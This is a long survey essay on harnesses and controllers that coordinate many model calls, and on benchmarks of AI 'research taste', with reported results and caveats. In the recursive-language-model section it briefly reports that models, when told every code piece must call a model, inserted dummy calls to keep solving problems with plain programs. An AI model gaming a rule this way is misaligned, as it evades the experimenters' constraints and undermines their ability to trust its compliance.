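If a model cannot ignore irrelevant text, a harness might remove it. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that two models had written with Shakespeare's plays in their context and added an instruction to check everything again. Gemma 4's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the context and to 71.8% with them removed, close to the 72.7% it achieved on the problems alone. Qwen3.5's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them, still well short of the 74.5% it achieved on the problems alone. Removing the plays made the check more effective for both models, but it did not always undo the harm from reasoning that had begun with them in the context.

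Prompting the models for maximum effort from the start had mixed results. It raised accuracy after the Shakespeare text by 2.7 points for Qwen3.5 and 3.9 for Gemma 4, but lowered it by 2.2 for gpt-oss-120b. That model wrote more with the new prompt, but its reasoning was still 51% shorter after the Shakespeare text, the same reduction as without the prompt.

In these experiments, the researchers knew which text to remove. Lee and colleagues tested three automatic methods that use a language model, Gemini 3, to improve the prompt or keep notes for the model doing the task. None made a noticeable difference. The methods removed only some of the distracting material and sometimes discarded information the task needed, because the editing model was open to the same distractions. A harness that divides a task among several model calls also has to separate relevant from distracting material each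 time it selects the input for a call.

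## Combining partial results over a long task

A system that makes hundreds of model calls on one problem accumulates partial results, such as half-finished proofs, failed attempts, criticisms of those attempts and conflicting answers. It has to decide which of them to trust, which to build on and which to submit. A bad decision here can do more harm than a bad step in the solution itself. The system may use its remaining calls to extend a false result, or discard a correct solution because it misjudged it.

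A system can decide whether to stop or retry by looking at one answer at a time. But over a long task, it must compare many results, and the record of its own work becomes a long input full of distractors.

### Producing a correct answer and choosing it

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, split the chance of success into two parts. Coverage is the chance that a run produces a correct solution at any point. Selection is the chance that the system submits a correct solution, given that the run contains one. Therefore

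chance of success = coverage × selection.

If 80% of runs produce at least one correct solution, and the system submits a correct one in 75% of those runs, it succeeds 60% of the time. Extra attempts might raise the first figure to 90%, but if having more candidates to choose from lowers the second to 65%, the success rate falls to 58.5%.

The loss from poor selection can be large. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. On average, a single attempt succeeded on about 68% of the tasks. When a model made five independent attempts, at least one passed the tests on 82.0% of the tasks. But when the model had to pick one of the five without seeing any test results, it succeeded on only 72.3%, so it got less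 than a third of the gain that perfect selection would have given.

The experiment also compared revising earlier attempts with starting afresh. Revision helped a great deal when models saw the test results after each attempt. They solved 87.1% of the tasks within five attempts, more than with five independent attempts. Without test results, models had to find failures themselves and revision hardly helped, with the last of the five attempts succeeding on only 69.3% of the tasks.

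### Control as a task of its own

Most agents read the whole history of the run and choose their next action in a single step. Dahal and colleagues at Meta built a harness that uses several separate model calls to make these decisions. In this approach, which they call agentic meta-reasoning, a controller decides what work to assign and workers carry it out, with the same language model in both roles.

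The harness stores everything the workers produce, along with the controller's notes. The controller carries only a short account of progress from one cycle to the next, and rewrites it each time. It also receives a list of titles and can retrieve the full text of any stored result. A worker receives only the task, an instruction and the stored results the controller has picked for it.

Suppose the workers have returned three attempts at a proof. The main argument of one looks sound, but it depends on a lemma that nobody has checked. The controller then goes through four stages:

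1. **Assess.** It reads the new attempts and judges each to be likely correct, incomplete or fundamentally flawed. It then updates its account to record that the first proof is promising but its lemma is unverified.
2. **Propose.** It lists possible next steps, such as checking the lemma, looking for a counterexample or trying a different method. It does not see the remaining budget at this stage, so a valuable but expensive idea can still make the list.
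3. **Evaluate.** It weighs the likely benefit of each proposal against the budget. The whole argument depends on the lemma, so a check may be worth more than another full attempt.
4. **Dispatch.** It writes the instruction for the worker and chooses what the worker will see. For the lemma, it passes on the proof and any criticisms of it. For a fresh attempt, it might pass on nothing.

If the check finds a case that the lemma does not cover, the controller can send the proof and the criticism to a worker for repair. If the lemma is false, the controller can abandon the approach. The controller finishes by submitting one of the stored results. It cannot write a new answer itself, because only workers produce solutions.

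The third stage is an informal version of the value of computation. The controller is prompted to give the expected gain and cost of each action and rate its value as high, medium or low, but it does not have to calculate anything. The prompts also include an instruction to continue when in doubt, because workers tend to be confident in answers that contain subtle errors.

### What the extra control achieved

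For comparison, the team built an agent with the same models, workers and maximum number of calls, but with direct control, meaning that it chooses each action in one call while reading its full history. In the main tests, each agent could use up to 100 calls per problem on three reasoning benchmarks: 30 difficult olympiad-style proofs, 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, and 507 LongCoT-mini problems that require keeping track of many steps. The limit was 1,200 calls on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour without seeing its code. The controller's calls counted towards the limit.

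| Model | Control | Proofs | ARC-AGI-2 | LongCoT-mini | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct | 82.7% | 77.5% | 53.5% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta-reasoning | 91.3% | 84.2% | 62.7% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Direct | 93.3% | 75.8% | 64.7% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Meta-reasoning | 94.6% | 79.2% | 65.1% | 71.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Direct | 78.0% | 77.5% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | Meta-reasoning | 80.2% | 80.0% | 66.5% | 67.2% |

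Meta-reasoning scored higher in all 12 comparisons, with average gains of 4.0 points on the proofs, 4.2 on ARC-AGI-2 and 3.6 on LongCoT-mini. Much of this came from Gemini, and the other two models gained an average of only 0.8 points on LongCoT-mini. Some of the differences are tiny, such as GPT-5.5's gain of about three marks out of 210 on the proofs. The consistent direction of the results is therefore more convincing than most of the individual gains.

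On ProgramBench, OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored 58.0% with GPT-5.5, which is 13.5 points below meta-reasoning. Direct control closed 5.7 points of that gap, so the new form of control accounts for the other 7.8. With Opus 4.8, meta-reasoning was only slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code, which scored 65.5%.

Part of the benefit of meta-reasoning came from continuing to work. Under direct control, GPT-5.5 stopped after using about 18% of its 1,200 calls on ProgramBench, and its score stayed near 64% whatever the limit. Meta-reasoning used nearly all the calls it was allowed, and its score with GPT-5.5 rose from 64.1% with 400 calls to 71.5% with 1,200. But more work alone does not explain the difference. With Opus 4.8, direct control went from 376 calls to 768 as the limit rose, but its score increased only from 62.7% to 65.3%.

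With a small call budget, the extra deliberation can hurt performance. With a limit of 400 calls on ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with meta-reasoning and 62.7% with direct control. A cycle of meta-reasoning normally uses at least four calls before any worker starts. If each cycle launches one single-call worker, a budget of 25 calls allows five workers, whereas a controller that decides in one call could launch 12. The same trade-off arose in PRODIGY when testing a rule took longer than the search it saved.

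On the proofs with Gemini, meta-reasoning also reused earlier work more than direct control did. It produced about twice as many worker results but about ten times as many links from earlier results to later ones. Direct control could have passed results on in the same way but seldom did. In most settings, meta-reasoning also produced a correct answer in more runs. The gains were largest with Gemini, at 20 percentage points on the proofs and 10 on LongCoT-mini. With Opus 4.8, the two methods performed almost the same on LongCoT-mini.

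The controller often judged the results better than the workers did. On the proofs, Gemini's confidence in its own work had an AUROC of 0.55, close to guessing, but its verdicts as controller reached 0.88. The same model did both jobs, so the improvement probably came from reviewing finished work with instructions to look for gaps. For GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini, the workers' confidence and the controller's verdicts were about equally good.

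Better verdicts did not always lead to better final choices. The agents usually submitted a result from the end of the longest chain of work, which often had several candidates. Dahal and colleagues compared the agents' choices with a random pick from those candidates, using only runs that contained a correct answer. On ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.5, meta-reasoning beat the random pick by 11 percentage points and direct control beat it by 3. On LongCoT-mini, the two agents chose about equally well with Opus 4.8, and direct control chose slightly better with Gemini. Meta-reasoning also did worse on LongCoT-mini's chess problems, apparently because further checking cast doubt on answers that were already correct.

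The team changed the four stages, the short account of progress and the controller's access to memory all at once, so it is unclear which of them helped. The short account alone might explain much of the gain. On the longest proof runs, the history used for direct control exceeded a million characters, while the account stayed in the thousands or tens of thousands. The comparison also did not hold computation equal, since calls vary in length and the agents used different shares of their allowance. The most important limit for the argument from experts is that the controller had no special training for its job. It followed a procedure that people had written, so its success is evidence that control matters in long tasks, but not that a model can learn control from experience.

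### Models trained to direct other models

The Japanese company Sakana AI has trained controllers that assign work to language models from several companies. In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built one such controller from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, training fewer than 20,000 parameters. At each turn, the controller picks one of seven models and has it plan, carry out a step or check the answer so far. The run ends when a checker accepts the answer, or after five turns.

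The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. An evolutionary method trains the coordinator by making slightly altered copies of it, testing them and combining the best. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, a coordinator trained this way scored 61.5%, compared with 25.3% for one trained with a basic form of reinforcement learning.

Trinity outscored each of its workers on four benchmarks, even when Xu and colleagues gave a single model five times as many tokens or five rounds of self-revision. Assigning roles and choosing models both helped. Trinity's average was 70.4%, which fell to 67.0% when the coordinator could not assign roles, and to 66.0% when it could assign roles but had to use GPT-5 every time.

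Some of this skill may be recognising the type of question. A simple classifier could use the coordinator's internal activity to identify, without error, which of the four benchmarks a question came from. Trinity's lead over the best single model was small on four unfamiliar benchmarks. It solved one more of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME and tied on a programming test.

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a larger coordinator, the seven-billion-parameter Conductor, to write a complete plan in words. A plan has up to five steps. Each step names a model, describes its subtask and lists the earlier answers that model may see. For one programming problem, the Conductor assigned one model to design an algorithm and another, which could see the design, to implement it.

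The Conductor learned through GRPO. A plan scored 0 if the harness could not read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to a correct answer. Training used 960 problems and ran for 200 rounds, during which the Conductor began to add planning and checking steps and learned to use more steps for programming than for factual questions.

On the four benchmarks it had trained for, the Conductor beat five rounds of self-revision by any of its workers, as well as four earlier methods for combining models. It used about three steps per question, and all but one of the other methods cost more. This is good evidence that training can improve how a system uses its calls. Self-revision is a fairly weak baseline, though, since Wang and colleagues found that without test results it did worse than independent attempts. A smaller Conductor with three billion parameters learned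 to pick the same workers but scored lower on LiveCodeBench. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of its instructions, so the larger Conductor had apparently learned to instruct the workers better, not just to pick the strongest ones.

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two commercial versions. Fugu picks one worker for each input. It first learned to predict how well each worker would do on a question, then trained on whole coding tasks with a pass-or-fail reward, using Trinity's evolutionary method. Fugu-Ultra writes plans and uses the Conductor's method and reward. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, Fugu-Ultra scored 73.7%, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8, the best of the three leading models in its pool. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it led by only 50.0% to 49.8%.

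These comparisons do not control for spending, and most of the scores for single models come from the models' developers. In another test, each system ran 123 experiments to improve a small language model. Fugu-Ultra got the best average result, but its lead over the next system was smaller than the variation between its own runs.

Sakana AI released newer versions in September 2026. According to its *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026), Fugu Max comes close to the best models at between a half and a sixth of the cost. The company charges $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. The cost of solving a problem also depends on how many tokens the system uses, so a low price per token is not enough to tell whether orchestration is the better use of a budget.

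### Harnesses that revise themselves

A system can also learn control without training any model. In harness evolution, a language model reads records of earlier attempts, rewrites the harness's prompts, tools and rules, and tries again. Wang and colleagues compared this with simpler methods, giving each method five rounds or attempts per task.

On Terminal-Bench, the simpler methods did better. Without test results, the evolved harness scored 67.4%, slightly below a single attempt with the original harness and well below the 72.3% for picking one of five independent attempts. With test results to learn from, it still scored only 69.7% on a single attempt. Earlier studies had often tuned a harness on the same tasks they used to evaluate it. Wang and colleagues conclude that much of the reported improvement came from repeated attempts, and that the evolved harnesses were of limited use on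 new tasks.

The result was different for long games with unfamiliar rules and detailed feedback along the way. With equal budgets, the model did 80% better on ARC-AGI-3 when it revised the harness separately for each game than when it only revised its attempts under a fixed harness, and 11% better on a second set of games. In both settings, models benefited most from looking back at their work when they had feedback from outside the model on how well it was going.

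### What is lost when models pass messages

Dividing a task among several calls has a cost even when the controller makes good decisions. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, derive it from a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let *C* be everything that a single model can see, *M* a message written from it and *Y* the correct answer. Then

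*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot reveal more about the answer than the text it summarises, so an ideal reader of the full text would do at least as well as an ideal reader of the summary.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require linking several facts. They gave a single model and five multi-agent designs the same number of reasoning tokens. The designs included a chain of workers, a debate and a group of independent workers with a judge. At every token budget except the smallest, the single model scored best or was statistically tied with the best. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for the debate and 37.6% for the chain. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the debate scored 37.0% and the single model 29.0%.

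However, real models are not ideal readers, and Tran and Kiela allow for this in their argument. If a model can't use the information in a long or noisy context, a well-chosen message can work better than the full text. This may explain why meta-reasoning kept improving in long runs where direct control stalled. Dahal and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

### Managing memory and calling a model within a model

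The benefit of a shorter context depends on what the system keeps. Dahal and colleagues mention several earlier systems, including MemGPT and Mem0, that give an agent a lasting memory outside its context window. But an agent may not use its memory well. In the meta-reasoning runs, Opus 4.8 wrote many notes that it never read again. Counting only stored texts that they retrieved at least once, controllers on two of the benchmarks read each of their own notes an average of 4.4 to 9.8 times and each worker result 1.9 to 3.3 times.

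The Conductor learned part of this skill, since each plan specifies which earlier answers a worker will see. RL rewarded those choices only through the final answer, and the main comparisons do not separate their effect from the effects of choosing workers and writing instructions. For Fugu-Ultra, Sakana AI added a fixed rule that workers within a plan can see one another's actions only through the results that the plan shares with them. Without this rule, the first worker's approach tended to determine what all the later workers did.

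*Recursive Language Models* (Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab, 2025) goes further in dividing up the context. The harness keeps a long input outside the model's context, as a variable in a Python program. The model writes code that passes a piece of the input to another model call and returns only the answer, and that call can make further calls. For example, to count how many of 500 letters mention a flood, the program could send each letter to a separate call and add up the answers, so no call has to read more than one letter.

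This basic version needs no special training. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) reports that it still performed strongly on million-token inputs in the OOLONG test, where models that read everything at once did substantially worse.

It did less well in Dahal and colleagues' experiments, scoring below direct control in all nine comparisons on the reasoning benchmarks when both were limited to 100 calls. But the team did not test the method as people normally use it. With full access to Python, the models often wrote programs that solved the problem outright. The other agents could not do this, and running the programs did not count toward the limit. The team first required every piece of code to call a model, but the models added dummy calls and kept solving problems with programs. So for eight of the nine comparisons, the team blocked loops, arithmetic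 and most other programming.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes how a model can also learn to open and close such calls as part of its own reasoning. The model works on each subproblem in a separate context and sees nothing else until it returns the answer. In the example of the unverified lemma, it could work through the proof in a separate context and return only the conclusion that the lemma holds. This would keep the details of the proof out of the main argument, but the model could not notice a mistake in them unless it decided to check the lemma again.

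## Judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing

A system that directs a long task still receives the task from someone else. Scientists also have to decide which tasks are worth the effort. This judgement, known as research taste, is the hardest test of the argument from experts. Feedback is slow, and a disappointing result can mean either that the idea was bad or that the experiment was poorly run. Someone who finishes two projects a year for 40 years has 80 results to learn from, while AlphaZero learned from millions of games. Scientists also rarely find out what the projects they turned down would have produced.

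Success is also hard to define, because a paper can attract hundreds of citations and still be wrong, or go unread for decades before it proves important. Scientists also have no list of legal moves to choose from, as players of a game do, so someone has to think of a good question before anyone can compare it with the alternatives.

In AI research, taste has fairly direct economic value because experiments use scarce computing power. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a LessWrong forum post, describes taste as a multiplier on computation, since a researcher who picks the right experiments learns more from the same hardware. In October 2026, a new benchmark measured that multiplier.

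### Efficiency on a set problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark fixes the problem and measures the other two on eight open-ended tasks from AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar one that they left out of the benchmark. In it, the researcher has about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million for training a small language model. The score is how well that model predicts good text, with every language counting equally. The collection has about 1.5 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu and how strictly to filter everything else, and testing each guess takes a training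 run.

The person or model under test only describes experiments in words, so that judgement can be tested separately from programming skill. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. It is not told whether a person or a model is in charge. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor common in AI work, within a total of 120 hours. The person or model sees scores on one set of data, but the final result depends on a hidden set.

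The team recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt became the baseline. Efficiency is then a ratio:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach a score / model's hours to reach the same score.

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the weaker run's final score and counts that run as having used all 40 hours. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. If the model's final score is one the expert reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10 / 40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combined the results with geometric means, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

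Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, which compares its typical run with the best human attempt on each task. Its runs cost an average of $282, against $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier's 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differ enormously between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any one model. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

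The quality of the models' final results has not accelerated in the same way. On a scale from a naive solution to the expert's, it has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. These trends are compatible because the last improvements in a run usually take the longest. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of the final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. Raising a model's result from 90% to 100% of that score, an 11% improvement, would then double its measured efficiency, from a multiplier of 0.5 to 1.

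Transcripts of the runs show that people still had an advantage in telling real improvements from chance. The strongest human researchers first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress.

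The tasks also required little invention. A language model with web access classified 540 of the models' chosen solutions and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The human solutions had none either. Of the human solutions, 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% changed a component.

A quick, reliable score probably helped the models too. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were so few tasks, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. Still, most real research has no such score, and on these four tasks models had to build their own substitute.

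Experiments take so long that thinking between them adds relatively little time. In one variant, Opus 5.0 was not allowed to sit idle until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though this gain was not statistically reliable, and its total cost rose by 53%. It began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment. This applies the idea of the value of computation to laboratory work, since an experiment is not worth running if the researcher can already predict its result. In a separate test, models predicted the results of 1,173 past experiments. Their accuracy was about halfway between that of guessing the previous score each time and the best that random variation allows.

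### Learning what a field values

A choice of research problem can't be scored within 40 hours, so researchers who want to train that skill need a substitute measure. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations. From 2.1 million papers, they built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one cited much more than the other. Their model, Scientific Judge, read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked one. They trained it with GRPO, the method behind R1-Zero, and rewarded it for picking the more cited paper.

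In tests, the judge saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows results for a judge built on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations in physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
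| Review scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

On the first test, the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%. The judge's gains lasted into the following year, and some carried over to other fields. Training on computer science alone raised its physics score by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 16.8 for training on all fields. The smallest models' gains are less impressive than they look. One with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, but its initial score was so far below 25% that it suggests the model had mostly been choosing by position, and that part of its improvement came from learning not to.

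Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. Scientific Thinker writes several ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This means no idea needs an absolute score. If four ideas win three, two, one and none of their comparisons, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

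Three other language models compared the 30-billion-parameter Thinker's ideas with those it produced before this training, and by majority vote they preferred the new ideas 81.5% of the time. They did so 83.0% of the time for follow-ups to papers published after the training period. Most of this improvement did not require training on citations, since a version trained with an ordinary model as the judge, one not trained on citations, won 73.0% and 70.5% of its comparisons, respectively.

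Citations may reflect popularity rather than quality, since they depend on fashion, the size of a field and who the authors are. To control for authorship, Tong and colleagues used pairs of papers linked to the same academic and matched for topic area and date, and training still improved accuracy by roughly 8 to 12 points. This matching doesn't rule out the influence of fashion. The judge also predicted online attention, which suggests that it partly learned to predict popularity. Its success with review scores is better evidence that it learned to recognize quality, although reviewers follow fashions too.

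A more serious weakness is that abstracts usually report results. The judge learned to recognise finished work that people would cite, but taste requires judging an idea before the work is done. Nobody carried out Scientific Thinker's ideas, so the only evidence that they are better is other models' judgments.

### From a direction to an approach

Another way to test foresight is to give models the literature up to a certain date and compare what they propose with what researchers did next. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with papers from January to August 2026. A judge model checked whether a proposal and a paper had the same problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, and rarer matches counted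 for more.

Two human papers rarely match fully either, so Zhong and colleagues used the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human level. The agents' overlap was about 26% of that level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals raised the overlap only slowly, and it levelled off well below the human level.

The agents often found the area the human researchers had worked in but proposed a different idea. In the field of automated research, agents that had an assigned topic and could read one another's proposals covered nearly all the tasks and methods in the human papers, but only about half of the human combinations of task and method. One of the paper's examples concerns models with many specialised parts, called experts, of which only a few process each token. Moving experts in and out of memory wastes time. The human researchers retrained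 the component that selects experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One agent left the model unchanged and proposed software to predict which experts it would need and fetch them early. Another agent, using the same language model, arrived at the human approach.

Agreement with a research community does not guarantee quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model in the study, matched the most human ideas but received by far the lowest ratings from human reviewers. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because researchers in 2026 could react to new tools and to one another's work, while the agents were shown nothing from after 2025. Four of the six models came out in 2026 and may have been trained on some of the papers, yet they matched fewer ideas than the two older ones. Most of the six are small or inexpensive, so the results may understate what the leading models can do.

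The human reviews are therefore the more useful evidence. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation and 20 points lower for expected success. The gap in expected success was 15 points for proposals that matched a human paper and 26 for those that matched none, so the unusual proposals seem to have been mostly weaker ideas rather than opportunities that people had missed. The comparison favors published papers, since researchers seldom publish ideas that failed. The reviewers also identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have influenced their scores.

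### Choosing among one's own experiments

None of those proposals was tested in an experiment. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) ran nearly every experiment that its models suggested. Six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, read seven language-processing papers from August and September 2026. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, set a threshold for a positive result in each, estimated the probability of reaching it and ranked the five. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of several copies. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, whatever their rank, and three models audited the results.

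The auditors and other AI judges found 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of the 73. Models working from the same paper often proposed similar experiments. For one paper, all eight single agents and teams built on the four larger models began with the same check of the paper's correctness argument.

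The agents were much worse at ranking their own ideas. Their first choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. The ranking's estimated advantage was 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write down their most obvious experiments first, then rank all of them in roughly the order they had written them.

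They also favoured experiments that were likely to succeed. Their first choice reached its threshold 47% of the time, and their last choice 29%. A positive result teaches little if everyone expected it, so a researcher with a small budget may do better with a riskier test. Half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds still produced informative evidence, usually against the hypothesis.

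Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, clearly better than the 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often such thresholds were reached. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well, so the agents' extra reading and design work did not measurably improve their forecasts.

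The agents were not compared with people, who might be no better at ranking their own ideas. The auditors had seen the results when they judged value, and two of the three auditing models had also proposed experiments. The rankings did not decide which experiments ran, so the agents had little reason to rank carefully.

### Experts who disagree

People can provide the standard for judging ideas only if they agree with one another. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had ten AI safety researchers rate 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After pairs of researchers discussed their ratings, agreement rose to 68% where the first rater felt strongly confident. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the text.

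The final benchmark contains 92 pairs in which a confident researcher rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance. Fable 5's agreement rose with longer reasoning, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

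Models did worst on pairs of proposals written in response to the same question, because they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it. Baig and colleagues had told both people and models not to do this. Removing the question improved accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. The question was another distractor, although it looks like the most important part of the prompt.

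In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could talk to one another and revise their ratings while the models could not, and that the researchers had agreed no better than chance before doing so. A reply accepted both points but argued that varying a model's reasoning effort is a more principled way to give it extra thinking. The objection is strong because, although the benchmark shows that models fail to predict these researchers' considered opinions, a lone researcher on a first reading might have failed too.

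There may be no single taste to learn. In *TIGER*, two doctoral researchers each rated 2,000 ideas, and Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on each researcher's ratings. The models predicted which of two new ideas their own researcher would prefer 77% of the time for one researcher and 80% for the other. A model trained on the other researcher's ratings was right about 75% of the time in both cases. A model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings was right only 54% and 46% of the time for the two researchers, although it predicted Gemini 3.7 Flash's preferences with 91% accuracy.

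The two researchers therefore had similar taste, which differed from the taste the language models shared. This is a reason for caution about studies in which one model judges another's ideas, as in the tests of Scientific Thinker. When Gu and colleagues used the personal models to train an idea generator, one researcher preferred its ideas to those of GPT-4.1 in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. With so few comparisons, these results could be due to chance, and GPT-4.1 was well over a year old.

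### Why the results seem to conflict

Opus 5.5 beat the best experts at one test of research taste, while models barely beat chance at another. Differences between models do not fully explain this gap, because Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tested in the experiments of both Jaffe and Sherburn and Kanke. The tests also require different skills and give models very different opportunities to correct themselves.

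| Test | What the model has to choose | What counts as right | Results it sees before choosing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | The next experiment on a set problem | A measured score | Every experiment so far |
| Kanke | The best of its own five experiments | AI auditors' view of the results | None |
| Tong and colleagues | The paper or idea with more impact | Citations, or a model's prediction of impact | None, except in training |
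| Zhong and colleagues | A problem and an approach | What researchers published next | None |
| Baig and colleagues | The better of two proposals | Researchers' opinions | None |

When an agent works on a set problem, a poor experiment wastes an hour or two, and the result helps with the next choice. AlphaZero learned in similar conditions, with a clear score and many chances to try again. An agent that has to rank five experiments in advance has no results to guide it. A model could therefore be excellent at improving a result step by step but mediocre at guessing which direction will succeed.

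Jaffe and Sherburn's score has plenty of room above the human results, so it can register superhuman judgement, whereas a test based on agreement with researchers cannot. On such a test, a model would lose marks for correctly preferring a proposal that ten researchers had underrated, and a brilliant approach that nobody tried in 2026 would count as a miss. Human reviewers give some protection against this, but they too can only guess how good an untried idea is.

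The fourth premise of the argument from experts is that machines can have the right kind of experience. Whether it holds so far depends on the part of taste in question. Experiments that finish in hours can provide this experience in large quantities, and Jaffe and Sherburn note that AI companies may not yet be training for this skill directly. Citations provide plenty of experience of what communities reward, but they arrive late and reflect fashion as well as merit. Nobody has found a plentiful and trustworthy signal for choosing problems well, and none of these studies measures the choice of problem by what the resulting work achieved.

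### Automating AI research

AI companies already delegate much of the work that follows the choice of an idea or experiment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents. According to Udinmwen's account of the report, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

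Those success rates measure how well agents carry out tasks that a researcher has already judged worth doing. An agent could complete all of them without being able to make that judgment itself. A rise from 46% to 90% would make research plans much quicker to carry out, whether the plans were good or bad.

OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), reports that people there still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. These findings do not show that the agents would plan badly, because a company may keep such decisions for its staff whatever its models can do, and a plan takes fewer words than a program. Kanke cites a similar finding by the evaluation organisation METR, which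 saw no evidence in early 2026 that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

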